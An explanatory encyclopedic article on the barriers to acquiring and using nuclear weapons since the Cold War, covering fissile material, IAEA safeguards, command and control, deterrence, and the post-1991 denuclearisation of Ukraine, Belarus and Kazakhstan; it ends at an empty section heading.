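# Barriers to acquiring and using nuclear weapons since the Cold War

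## What stands between an actor and a usable nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei and, in larger designs, also from fusing them. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no one has used one in war since. Nine states now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's widely cited yearly count, reported in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), puts the total at an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were usable, meaning they were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Russia and the United States own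 around 83% of the usable warheads. The global stockpile of usable warheads has begun to grow, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it roughly 130 above the estimate for a year earlier.

The physics behind nuclear weapons is eighty years old, yet few states own them, and there is no publicly known case since 1991 of anyone stealing one, selling one or launching one without authority. An actor who wants a usable weapon, whether a government, a terrorist group or a disloyal officer, can either make one or gain control of one that a state has already built. Making one requires a supply chain of materials, plants and specialists, which inspectors and export officials monitor. Gaining control of an existing weapon means getting past the guards, locks and command procedures around it. The behaviour of states is a third barrier to both, because governments decide whether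 to build a bomb, give one to somebody else or fire one.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government, judged it highly unlikely that terrorists would get hold of a state's nuclear weapon. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), they are more likely to look for material for an improvised nuclear device or a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An improvised nuclear device would be unreliable and probably much weaker than a military weapon, though still catastrophic in a city. A stolen weapon would be dangerous even if the thieves could never set it off, because they could try to use its nuclear material, the hardest ingredient to get, in an improvised device.

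### The scarce ingredient

That ingredient is fissile material, either highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which the fissile isotope makes up 20% or more, or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. The fissile isotope makes up less than 1% of mined uranium, and raising that share takes an industrial plant. For plutonium, a country needs a reactor to produce it and a separate plant to extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and spent most of its money on making fissile material.

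The National Academies committee found plenty of open information about improvised nuclear devices, some of it of doubtful accuracy, and concluded that getting enough fissile material is still the most significant barrier. No terrorist group has had the means to produce its own, so a group would have to steal the material, buy it or receive it from a state. Al-Qaeda is among the groups that have tried to get it.

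Weapons-usable material can now be stolen from fewer places. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security* counts 20 states with at least a kilogram of it, down from 40 in 2005. The world's total has hardly changed, so the gain is having fewer sites and governments to worry about. Because fissile materials also have civilian uses, officials cannot ban them and have to track them instead.

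A government that wants its own production needs money, specialists and an administration that can sustain a large project for years. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe a "personalist paradox". Dictators who rule without institutional checks are the most likely to start a secret programme, and by their account the only rulers to have tried after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These dictators also tend to have weakened the bureaucracy that a major industrial project depends on, although North Korea still managed to build a weapon.

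Producing the material for a weapon is also easier to detect than weaponisation, the final work of turning that material into a deliverable weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium release detectable emissions or need large, observable structures, whereas weaponisation can take place in small laboratories. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material, as both the constraint and the warning sign. But a country that has mastered the centrifuge, the machine that most enrichment plants now use, can build a fairly small plant, and an undeclared one is very hard to find.

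### Treaty, inspectors and suppliers

The legal basis for monitoring fissile material is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, and in return these five promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined and then announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which the treaty permits on three months' notice.

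The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its material and facilities and reports on them regularly. Inspectors compare these reports with what they find through site visits, seals, cameras and operating records. They aim to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the declared material is and how much there is. If inspectors lose access for long enough, the record breaks, and a later visit may not be able to restore it.

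For two decades, inspectors checked whether a country's declaration was correct but not whether it was complete, a distinction used by NTI, a Washington organisation working on nuclear risks. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from about 2009 by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, traces this deliberate limit to the negotiations of 1969–71. Some states feared industrial espionage, so the standard agreement confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. The IAEA could also ask for a special inspection anywhere in a country, but by the time of the paper it had done so only once over a suspected undeclared activity, in North Korea in 1993. Governments assumed that a secret production chain, separate from the declared one, was beyond most countries and would be easy to spot, so a cheat would have to divert material from places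 the inspectors already visited.

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities every year, yet they missed almost all of a large weapons programme that international teams uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counts thirty sites with nuclear activities, of which Iraq had declared one. Much of the programme was far from the declared site, but some of it was in buildings there that the inspectors had no right to enter, according to DFAT. The first evidence of uranium enrichment came from microscopic particles on the clothes of hostages whom the Iraqis had held.

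Intelligence services had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Hirsch (2004) recounts that prewar estimates suggested Iraq needed at least four or five years to produce enough material for a bomb, but the programme turned out to be far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. In the volume edited by Narang and Sagan, Christopher Clary reports that UN inspectors identified 21 nuclear-related facilities in the month after the war, and that American targeters had known of only eight of them when the fighting stopped.

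The reform took six years. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the agency began a programme in 1993 to improve its chances of finding what states had not declared. Some measures, such as environmental sampling and satellite images, fell within its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the agency's board approved a model text called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it reports on its whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and on the manufacture and trade of key equipment. Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. They may also visit other places they have questions about if they give 24 hours' notice.

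The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even where the protocol applies, the agency is slow to reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. A year after that count, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force.

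The protocol's effectiveness is difficult to judge from its record. DFAT pointed out that the major violations between 1997 and about 2009, in Libya, Iran and probably Syria, all involved states without one. That may mean that the protocol deters cheating, or only that cheats avoid signing. Its wider rights of access also help little unless somebody has told the inspectors where to look, and weaponisation work, which may involve no nuclear material, is easier to conceal than enrichment.

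Export controls cover the trade in equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting countries after India's first nuclear test in 1974, keeps one list of goods made specially for nuclear use and another of dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Members agree to require licences for these exports and to refuse suspicious sales. Officials reviewing a sale have what the buyer tells them and whatever intelligence services can add. Inspectors had less information when DFAT's paper was published. States with an Additional Protocol reported exports of specially made equipment but did not have to report dual-use sales or refused sales. A series of refusals across several countries can be the clearest sign of a secret programme, but no single exporter would notice the pattern.

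None of these rules stops a state from building the capacity to make a weapon while putting off the decision to make one. Scholars call this hedging, and a government can do much of it lawfully, under inspection, as part of a civilian programme.

### Possessing a weapon and being able to use it

Once a weapon exists, the barriers to using it involve people rather than materials. Custody means physically possessing and guarding a weapon, and operational control means being able to give an order to use it that others will carry out. Different people often have custody and control. For example, a sentry at a storage bunker has custody but no operational control, which a president may have without ever seeing a warhead. A thief gains custody, but whether the thief can use the weapon depends on devices such as the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable until higher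 authority releases it. The National Academies committee noted that all American weapons have use controls of some kind, but little is publicly known about those of other countries.

A crew may have everything it physically needs to fire a weapon but lack the authority to do so. In that situation, only discipline and training prevent an unauthorised launch.

According to Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, a command system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that an enemy has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis if it believes a clever first strike could leave a country unable to respond. He also warned that a single accidental or unauthorised explosion could start a war that nobody chose.

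Measures that ensure nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered tend to weaken those that ensure they are never used otherwise, a tension known as the always/never problem. A government that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications, can keep its weapons assembled and let commanders fire on their own judgement. This makes the arsenal harder to disable but easier to misuse. If the government is more worried about accidents or its own officers, it can store weapons in pieces and keep every decision in the capital, but it will take longer to respond, and an enemy may destroy the weapons before they are ready. Even a commander who is not rebelling may use weapons without authorisation. *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (Arceneaux 2021) includes the case of a commander who is about to be overrun and fires without asking, so as not to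 lose the weapons to the enemy.

Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article from the winter of 1992–93, applied this reasoning to countries whose arrangements were secret. Reliable data were scarce, so he deduced their likely arrangements from the pressures a new nuclear state would face. He distinguishes two broad approaches. Under assertive control, political leaders keep decisions and weapons close, through central authority and often through locks. Under delegative control, they give field commanders the weapons and the discretion to use them, and rely on their professionalism. Assertive control better prevents accidental or unauthorized use (the "never" requirement) but makes it less certain that weapons will work when leaders order their use (the "always" requirement). Delegative control has the opposite effect.

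Later writers have found the pair too static. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* that all states delegate at some point, because a soldier, pilot or sailor must eventually be able to fire. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry launch orders.) Arceneaux sorts states by whether they hand over the ability to use weapons in peacetime, early in a crisis or only late in one. In a chapter of the volume that Narang and Sagan edited, Arceneaux and Feaver explain that delegation in peacetime carries a constant risk of unwanted use, and that delegation early in a crisis has dangers of its own. A state that waits for a crisis to begin looks safe on an ordinary day, but as tension rises it assembles its weapons and passes them to units in a hurry. An opponent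 may read this as preparation for an attack, and it happens just when the state's leaders know least about what is going on.

Arceneaux traces the choice between early delegation and central control to three conditions. A neighbouring enemy with stronger conventional forces and a highly independent army each push a state towards early delegation, while serious domestic threats to the regime push it towards central control. He tested this on India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, partly through interviews with officials. Better evidence is hard to get because outsiders mostly infer command arrangements from a state's declared strategy, and nuclear states so rarely leave their peacetime footing that nobody has seen how most of these systems behave under attack.

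Locks and codes provide only part of the control over weapons in any of these systems. Feaver told the senators that rules matter more than hardware, and that people matter more than either. Past reviews of the American system found faulty equipment less often than rules that had unintended effects and staff who worked around cumbersome procedures. He describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter control from above gives subordinates a stronger incentive to invent shortcuts that the people at the top do not know about.

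### Why states hold back

Inspections and locks slow a determined government, but they do not explain why most countries that could build a bomb have not, or why none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has used one in war since 1945.

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. When two states each have forces that would survive a first strike, attacking is suicidal, and both know it. The theory fits the American–Soviet rivalry fairly well, but Narang and Sagan list several objections. The Cold War produced a worrying number of near misses. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why nuclear states have not used these weapons against enemies that had none. Smaller arsenals may not survive a first strike at all, which gives their owners a reason to fire early. Deterrence also may not have faced its hardest test yet, because no nuclear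 power since 1945 has been in a war with enough at stake.

A norm better explains restraint towards non-nuclear enemies. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that moral revulsion at nuclear weapons hardened over the decades into a "nuclear taboo". Others see only a tradition of non-use, which leaders have followed out of prudence and could abandon if nuclear use seemed prudent. Survey experiments by Scott Sagan, Benjamin Valentino and Janina Dill give the sceptics some support, since members of the public in several democracies were willing to approve nuclear strikes and showed little sign of a taboo. Survey respondents do not carry a president's responsibility, so the finding is better evidence of how little public opinion would restrain a leader than of what the leader would do. By 2018, Tannenwald herself was writing of a "vanishing" taboo.

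A country has less need for nuclear weapons if it is under a nuclear umbrella, meaning that a nuclear power has promised to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. Germany, Japan and South Korea have the industry to build a bomb but have relied on the American promise instead. The arrangement lasts as long as they believe in that promise. SIPRI reports that in 2025 Germany and several other European states showed interest in adding French and British protection to American protection. That is a sign of doubt about the American promise, but these governments have not started nuclear weapons programmes of their own.

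Fear of punishment is the hardest of these explanations to weigh. A government that starts a secret programme risks sanctions, the loss of trade and technology, and possibly air strikes like those Israel and the United States have carried out against Iran. States deterred by these threats never start a programme, so the visible cases are mostly those where deterrence failed. Narang and Sagan count Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya as aspirants that have fallen short since the Cold War, and observe that halting or stalling their programmes led to long crises and wars. The threat of attack can also encourage states to seek nuclear weapons, because leaders who expect an invasion may conclude that only a bomb will prevent it. Analysts believe that fear of foreign-imposed regime change has strongly shaped North Korea's nuclear policy. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned in 2026 that influential people,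 including some world leaders, were recommending nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

Fear of retaliation also discourages a state from giving a weapon to terrorists. Investigators can study a captured weapon, or the debris of an explosion, to identify or rule out likely sources, so a government could not count on staying anonymous. But this reasoning, like the rest, assumes that the government controls its arsenal. The National Academies committee said that an economic collapse in Pakistan or the fall of the Kim regime in North Korea could lead to a loss of control over weapons, material or expertise. It added that such collapses can be sudden and hard to predict, as the breakup of the Soviet Union showed.

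## The Soviet arsenal after 1991 in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons were left in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The last three did not face the supply-chain barrier that holds back most would-be nuclear powers, because they already had finished weapons on their territory. The historian Mariana Budjeryn (2022) writes in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* that there was a risk of the largest single wave of proliferation. Instead, by the end of 1996 all three countries had sent every warhead to Russia and joined the NPT as non-nuclear states.

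According to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, a scholars' forum on Budjeryn's work (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), it was unclear for three days during the failed coup of August 1991 who controlled the arsenal. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union at an end, and on 25 December its last president, Mikhail Gorbachev, handed the launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Five days later eleven former republics agreed to keep the weapons under a joint command. The Russian president would decide on their use, in agreement with the leaders of the other three states that had them. The joint command soon proved unworkable, and Moscow set out to move all the warheads to Russia.

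Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited arsenals of very different sizes. Strategic weapons are those carried by long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and tactical weapons are shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range forces | 176 missiles, 44 bombers | 104 missiles, 40 bombers | 81 missiles |
| Strategic warheads | about 1,900 | about 1,410 | 81 |
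| Tactical warheads | about 2,500 | undisclosed | probably over 400 |
| Last tactical warheads left | May 1992 | early 1992 | mid-1992 or May 1993 |
| Last strategic warheads left | 31 May 1996 | 24 April 1995 | 23 November 1996 |
| Joined the NPT | 5 December 1994 | 14 February 1994 | July 1993 |

Ukraine had more strategic warheads than Britain, France and China combined. The Ukrainian figures come from *The Trilateral Process* (2011) by Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations. The figure of 1,410 warheads for Kazakhstan comes from NTI's *Kazakhstan Nuclear Overview*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Last Warhead Leaves Kazakhstan* (1995) cites a Russian army newspaper for the day the last of them left. Orda.kz's *From Missiles to Scrap* dates the removal of Kazakhstan's tactical weapons to early 1992.

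The sources on Belarus are less consistent. NTI's *Belarus Overview* lists the number of tactical weapons there as unknown, but a White House statement of November 1996, published by the Acronym Institute, counted more than 500 strategic and tactical warheads in 1991. At most 81 of those can have been on the single-warhead missiles. Pifer writes that all Soviet tactical weapons were back in Russia by the middle of 1992, whereas NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* says the transfer from Belarus ended in May 1993.

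### Ukrainian guards and Russian launch codes

Ukraine had custody of the missiles in its silos, but Russia had operational control. The system that authorised a launch ran from Moscow, and only the Russian president had the codes. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had a hotline for consulting the other leaders. He also asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" to stop any launch from Ukrainian soil, but they could not provide one.

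Kravchuk did obtain a veto, though no crisis ever tested it. Budjeryn calls it procedural because it worked only if General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, refused to carry out a Russian order that Kravchuk had not approved. Pifer remembered Ukrainian officials describing what sounded like a firmer veto, in which a launch needed orders from both Moscow and Kravchuk. In her reply to Pifer and colleagues, Budjeryn argued that both accounts describe the same arrangement. Kravchuk could give or withhold a spoken order, but he relied on the general's loyalty to enforce his decision.

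Outsiders took longer to learn who had physical custody of the warheads. American officials assumed that Russian troops guarded them in storage, with Ukrainians forming an outer ring. In the autumn of 1993, Ukrainian officials told them that the only Russian forces in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet, and Moscow confirmed that Ukrainians alone were guarding the warheads. Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* placed the central storage sites under Russian authority. She has since corrected this, citing a memoir by a former Ukrainian missile general who wrote that the sites passed to Ukraine's armed forces in 1992. Ukraine therefore had custody of strategic warheads for about four years, though it had no means of firing them.

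Russian commanders were surprisingly calm about this. Retired officers told Pifer that they had trusted their Ukrainian counterparts because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces. As a precaution, they had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. It is also hard to say whom the officers in Ukraine served in these years. Ukrainian officials said that all military personnel outside the Black Sea Fleet had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992, but Budjeryn dates the senior missile commanders' oath to February 1994.

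Tactical weapons worried Moscow more. According to unconfirmed allegations, a field commander could use one without higher approval. Budjeryn wrote that all of these weapons had coded locks (permissive action links). Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar who contributed to the 2025 forum, doubts this. She cites the general who ran the Russian defence ministry's nuclear directorate, who said Russia's own forces were not fully equipped with such locks until 1993.

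In early 1992 Kravchuk suspended the transfer of tactical weapons, saying that Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them. Russian officials warned that weapons left in Ukraine might "be destroyed at their current locations". The transfers resumed within weeks. According to Sinovets, the Ukrainian defence ministry, then under heavy Russian influence, sent the weapons off without the consent of the country's civilian leaders. On 6 May Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half of them had gone. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet. Soldiers had moved nuclear weapons out of the country without its president knowing, because either his own ministry or the Russians had not kept him informed.

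### Whether Kyiv could have taken full control

Scholars and former officials disagree about whether Ukraine could have gained operational control as well. American officials at the time believed it might have the technical ability, though they thought Russian warnings about its intentions were overstated. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, based on archival papers, reports that a future CIA director concluded that Ukraine had the means to operate an arsenal. At her book launch, summarised in the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), Budjeryn described keeping the weapons as a real but high-risk option. Robin Möser, another contributor to the forum, stresses that Ukraine never tried to acquire operational control. That may well be right, but it is evidence about Ukraine's intentions rather than its ability.

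There is less dispute about the cost. Shortly after independence, senior officers of the missile army spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials reviewing what an independent force would require. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, and many warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and no Soviet test data with which to check whether ageing warheads still worked. An independent force would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking fast. Pifer suspects that the government kept the review quiet because publishing it would have weakened its negotiating position.

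Ukraine's deeper problem was that its industry could build missiles but not replace the warheads. Its factories had made about 70% of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles, but it had no plant to enrich the uranium it mined and none to separate plutonium. Its efforts to change that went no further than a feasibility study for an enrichment facility. Because Ukraine had inherited finished weapons, it could do without its own fissile material for perhaps a decade. After that, it would have needed a fuel cycle like any other aspiring nuclear power, and would have had to build it while two governments determined to stop it were watching.

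### From Lisbon to Budapest

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, pledged in July 1990, before independence, that the country would be non-nuclear. The explosion at the Chornobyl nuclear power plant four years earlier had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear and against Moscow. After 1991, the argument was mostly about the terms for giving up the weapons. By Pifer's account, Ukrainian officials wanted to know what would protect the country once the weapons were gone and who would pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. They also wanted compensation for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which can be diluted into reactor fuel, and a say in how and where the weapons would be eliminated.

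Officials in the first Bush administration disagreed about whether to remove the weapons from Russia's neighbours. Some, including Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, opposed removal because they saw a Ukrainian deterrent as a useful check on Russia. James Baker, the secretary of state, thought a nuclear rivalry between Russia and its neighbours was in nobody's interest. His view became policy, and the United States wanted only one nuclear successor to the Soviet Union.

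The first step was the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992. It preserved START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, by making Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties in place of the Soviet Union. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time", and Kravchuk pledged in a separate letter to eliminate every nuclear weapon in Ukraine within seven years. Russia's parliament then ruled that START I could not take effect until all three had joined the NPT. This made Ukraine's accession more urgent for Washington, which gave Kyiv more bargaining power.

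Over the next eighteen months Ukraine's position hardened. Members of the Rada argued that the country, as a successor to the Soviet Union, owned the weapons on its soil, and in July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that made the same claim. Ownership supported a claim to compensation, and Ukrainian officials spoke of their country as a temporary nuclear power. The NPT recognized as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so Ukraine could join only as a non-nuclear state. Russian diplomats held that it could not do so while claiming to own nuclear weapons.

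Relations with Russia were getting worse for other reasons. In the same month, the Russian parliament voted that Sevastopol, the main port of Ukrainian Crimea, was a Russian city. Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced a settlement at Massandra in September, but it collapsed almost at once amid a quarrel over whether Ukraine had agreed to give up "all" the weapons or had struck out the word. In November the Rada ratified START I with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow both rejected the ratification. One condition would have required Ukraine to eliminate only 42% of the warheads.

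American officials had left most of the negotiating to Kyiv and Moscow, but now they joined the talks. On 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in them with fuel rods for Ukrainian power stations. In the first ten months Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 missile warheads in exchange for fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling missiles, silos and bombers, and advanced Russia $60 million to start making the fuel.

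Private letters between the presidents contained two further promises. Kravchuk committed Ukraine to finish by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want his parliament to see. Yeltsin agreed to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons that had left in 1992, which he did not want other former republics to hear about in case they asked for the same. The two governments later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt.

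Security was the most delicate part of the negotiations. Ukraine had asked for a treaty with guarantees, but the Americans refused to promise it what they promised their NATO allies and offered "assurances" instead. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so the American delegation stated for the negotiating record that the word in those texts carried the weaker English meaning.

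In February 1994 the Rada ratified START I without its earlier conditions. In November it voted to join the NPT, while again declaring Ukraine an owner of nuclear weapons. Diplomats resolved this with a covering note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state. They agreed on its wording only hours before the ceremony in Budapest on 5 December 1994, where Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the NPT (Budjeryn 2018, *Security for Disarmament*). The signatories promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Most of this repeated pledges they had made elsewhere, and the text specified no consequences for breaking them. Washington regarded the memorandum as a political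 commitment, while Kyiv published it in a collection of its international treaties.

The exchange went smoothly. Trains carried warheads to Russia on an agreed monthly schedule, Russia sent fuel rods in return, and Ukrainian experts watched the dismantling in Russia. A dispute over the debt write-off nearly held up the last shipments in May 1996, but the final two trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

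### Nunn-Lugar and Project Sapphire

The American money came from a programme named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and later called Cooperative Threat Reduction. Congress first authorised it in 1991, with $400 million to help reduce the former Soviet arsenal. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, describe the programme as Pentagon money redirected to dismantling a former enemy's weapons.

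With American help, Ukraine removed all 176 missiles from their silos and destroyed the silos, finishing in October 2001. It also cut up most of its bombers, but transferred some bombers and missiles to Russia in exchange for debt relief. In Kazakhstan, the programme's funding and the Russian military's cooperation led to the removal of the warheads by 1995, according to the National Security Archive.

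The work inside Russia was mainly protective. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes joint programmes to secure weapons and fissile material and to install radiation detectors at land and sea borders. The results are harder to measure than the destruction of silos, because prevented thefts leave no trace. The committee concedes that it is difficult to verify what any single programme contributed. It considers the cooperation with Russia "no longer operative" since Russia's first invasion of Ukraine, in 2014, and reports greater uncertainty about the security of Russia's nuclear stockpile, the world's largest. The American energy and defence departments still run successor programmes in other countries.

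Fissile material outside the weapons was a separate danger, because a thief or buyer could acquire it without having to get past launch codes or any other lock on a finished weapon. In 1994, in an operation called Project Sapphire, the United States and Kazakhstan moved about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan to the United States, so it no longer had to be guarded in Kazakhstan. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists the operation as part of the Nunn-Lugar programme. The uranium was not part of any missile, so neither the START I limits nor the agreements on returning warheads to Russia covered it.

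The former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, also in Kazakhstan, took much longer to secure. During the economic collapse of the 1990s, people scavenged metal from the abandoned tunnels. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Nuclear Testing in Kazakhstan*, they were also looking for plutonium. Between 2005 and 2012, Kazakh, American and Russian teams sealed many of the tunnels and boreholes that held sensitive material.

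### Command, money and the rules of the treaty

One explanation for the peaceful outcome is that central command stayed intact. Moscow kept the codes, officers on both sides of the new borders kept following their old procedures, and nobody could sell or fire a weapon on their own. No evidence emerged to support rumours that Kazakhstan had sold warheads to Iran, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Kazakhstan Special Weapons* states that Russian forces always kept operational control there. The other explanation is that the United States and Russia paid the three states to give up the weapons, with fuel, debt relief and money for dismantling.

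The timing suggests that central command explains the removal of tactical weapons from Ukraine better than compensation does. Soldiers following orders had moved them out by May 1992, about seventeen months before Washington and Kyiv concluded the agreement that Ukraine needed to receive any Nunn-Lugar money.

Money mattered far more in the removal of the strategic weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes and could prevent an unauthorised launch, but the codes did not let it remove warheads from bunkers that Ukrainian troops guarded. Ukraine released the warheads in instalments, in exchange for deliveries of fuel, and nearly stopped at the end because of an unpaid debt.

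Belarus and Kazakhstan complicate both accounts. Their missiles were under the same central command as Ukraine's, but they haggled much less. In the forum by Pifer and colleagues, Möser highlights an observation from Budjeryn's book that a government's willingness to give up its claim depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Kazakhstan wavered in early 1992 but settled for non-nuclear status by May. Belarus never looked likely to hold out, although RFE/RL (1996) reported that its president had talked of halting the withdrawal in protest at NATO's plans to expand.

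Budjeryn herself gives much of the credit to the existing rules. In *Structure amid change* (2026), she argues that the NPT and the American–Soviet arms treaties had already determined which options counted as legitimate for both the new states and Washington. Ukraine's claim to be a temporary nuclear power failed partly because no treaty provided for that status. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* quotes her as calling the NPT "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge. Her argument is a persuasive addition, though the effect of the rules is hard to separate from pressure by the two powers enforcing them.

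None of this did much to secure loose fissile material. The National Academies committee writes that the sudden loss of central control left Russian stocks vulnerable, and some stolen material did reach the black market. Soviet security had relied on closed borders and a strong state. When these were gone, a disciplined military organisation still guarded the warheads, but uranium in factories often had very little protection. The case for purchased cooperation is strongest here, because no chain of command was already protecting the material.

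### Whether Ukraine should have kept the weapons

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the promises it had made in Budapest. Many Ukrainians have since concluded that disarmament was a mistake. According to an article in the National Security Archive's collection, President Volodymyr Zelensky and some of his aides have said this in moments of anger.

*Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* makes the case at length, citing a remark by Eduard Shevardnadze, the last Soviet foreign minister, that "just one nuclear missile" in Ukrainian hands would have been enough to protect the country's independence. Yuri Kostenko, who led Ukraine's delegation in the talks with Russia, argued in the 1990s that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made its territory safer. *The National Interest* also argues that some people saw the danger at the time. In late 1991 Baker asked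 one of Gorbachev's advisers whether the arrangements might lead to a war with Ukraine. When the adviser asked what sort of war, Baker answered, "A normal war."

The weapons were useless to Ukraine in 1991 because Moscow held the codes, but some American officials believed Ukraine could have changed that. Time and money are stronger reasons to doubt that Ukraine could have kept a deterrent. It would have needed years and billions of dollars to build a force it could rely on, and Russia would have known what it was doing. Moscow had already threatened to destroy tactical weapons where they stood. Pifer believes that trying to keep the strategic ones could have caused a crisis with Russia, so the effort to build a deterrent might have provoked a Russian attack.

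Budjeryn writes that a Ukraine that had refused to join the NPT "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". Pifer reckons it would have lost its partnerships with the United States and NATO, large-scale Western aid and Western backing for International Monetary Fund loans during an economic collapse. It is hard to say whether such a country would have been more secure in 2014, but it would have been poorer and had fewer partners. Western arms and money have been essential to Ukraine's defence since 2022.

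Ukraine was compensated for giving up the weapons, contrary to the complaint in The National Interest that it received nothing in return. In *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), the National Security Archive points out that fuel from the warheads helped generate Ukraine's electricity for a decade, and that the country also shed oil and gas debts and a deteriorating stockpile that was dangerous to keep. The security half of the exchange went badly. American officials would not give a guarantee in the 1990s, and Ukraine lacked the leverage to get one. Budjeryn adds that in 2014 Ukraine made too little use of the assurances it had from Washington and London.

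Baker's question shows that the possibility of a Russian invasion had occurred to people in power. But Budjeryn, drawing on interviews and archives, found no widespread fear in Kyiv of a major war with Russia, and the loudest advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States than Russia. Pifer, who helped to negotiate the deal and defends it, accepts that the process might have ended quite differently if Ukraine's leaders had seriously believed that Russia would one day invade.

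## United States: launch safeguards and two security failures

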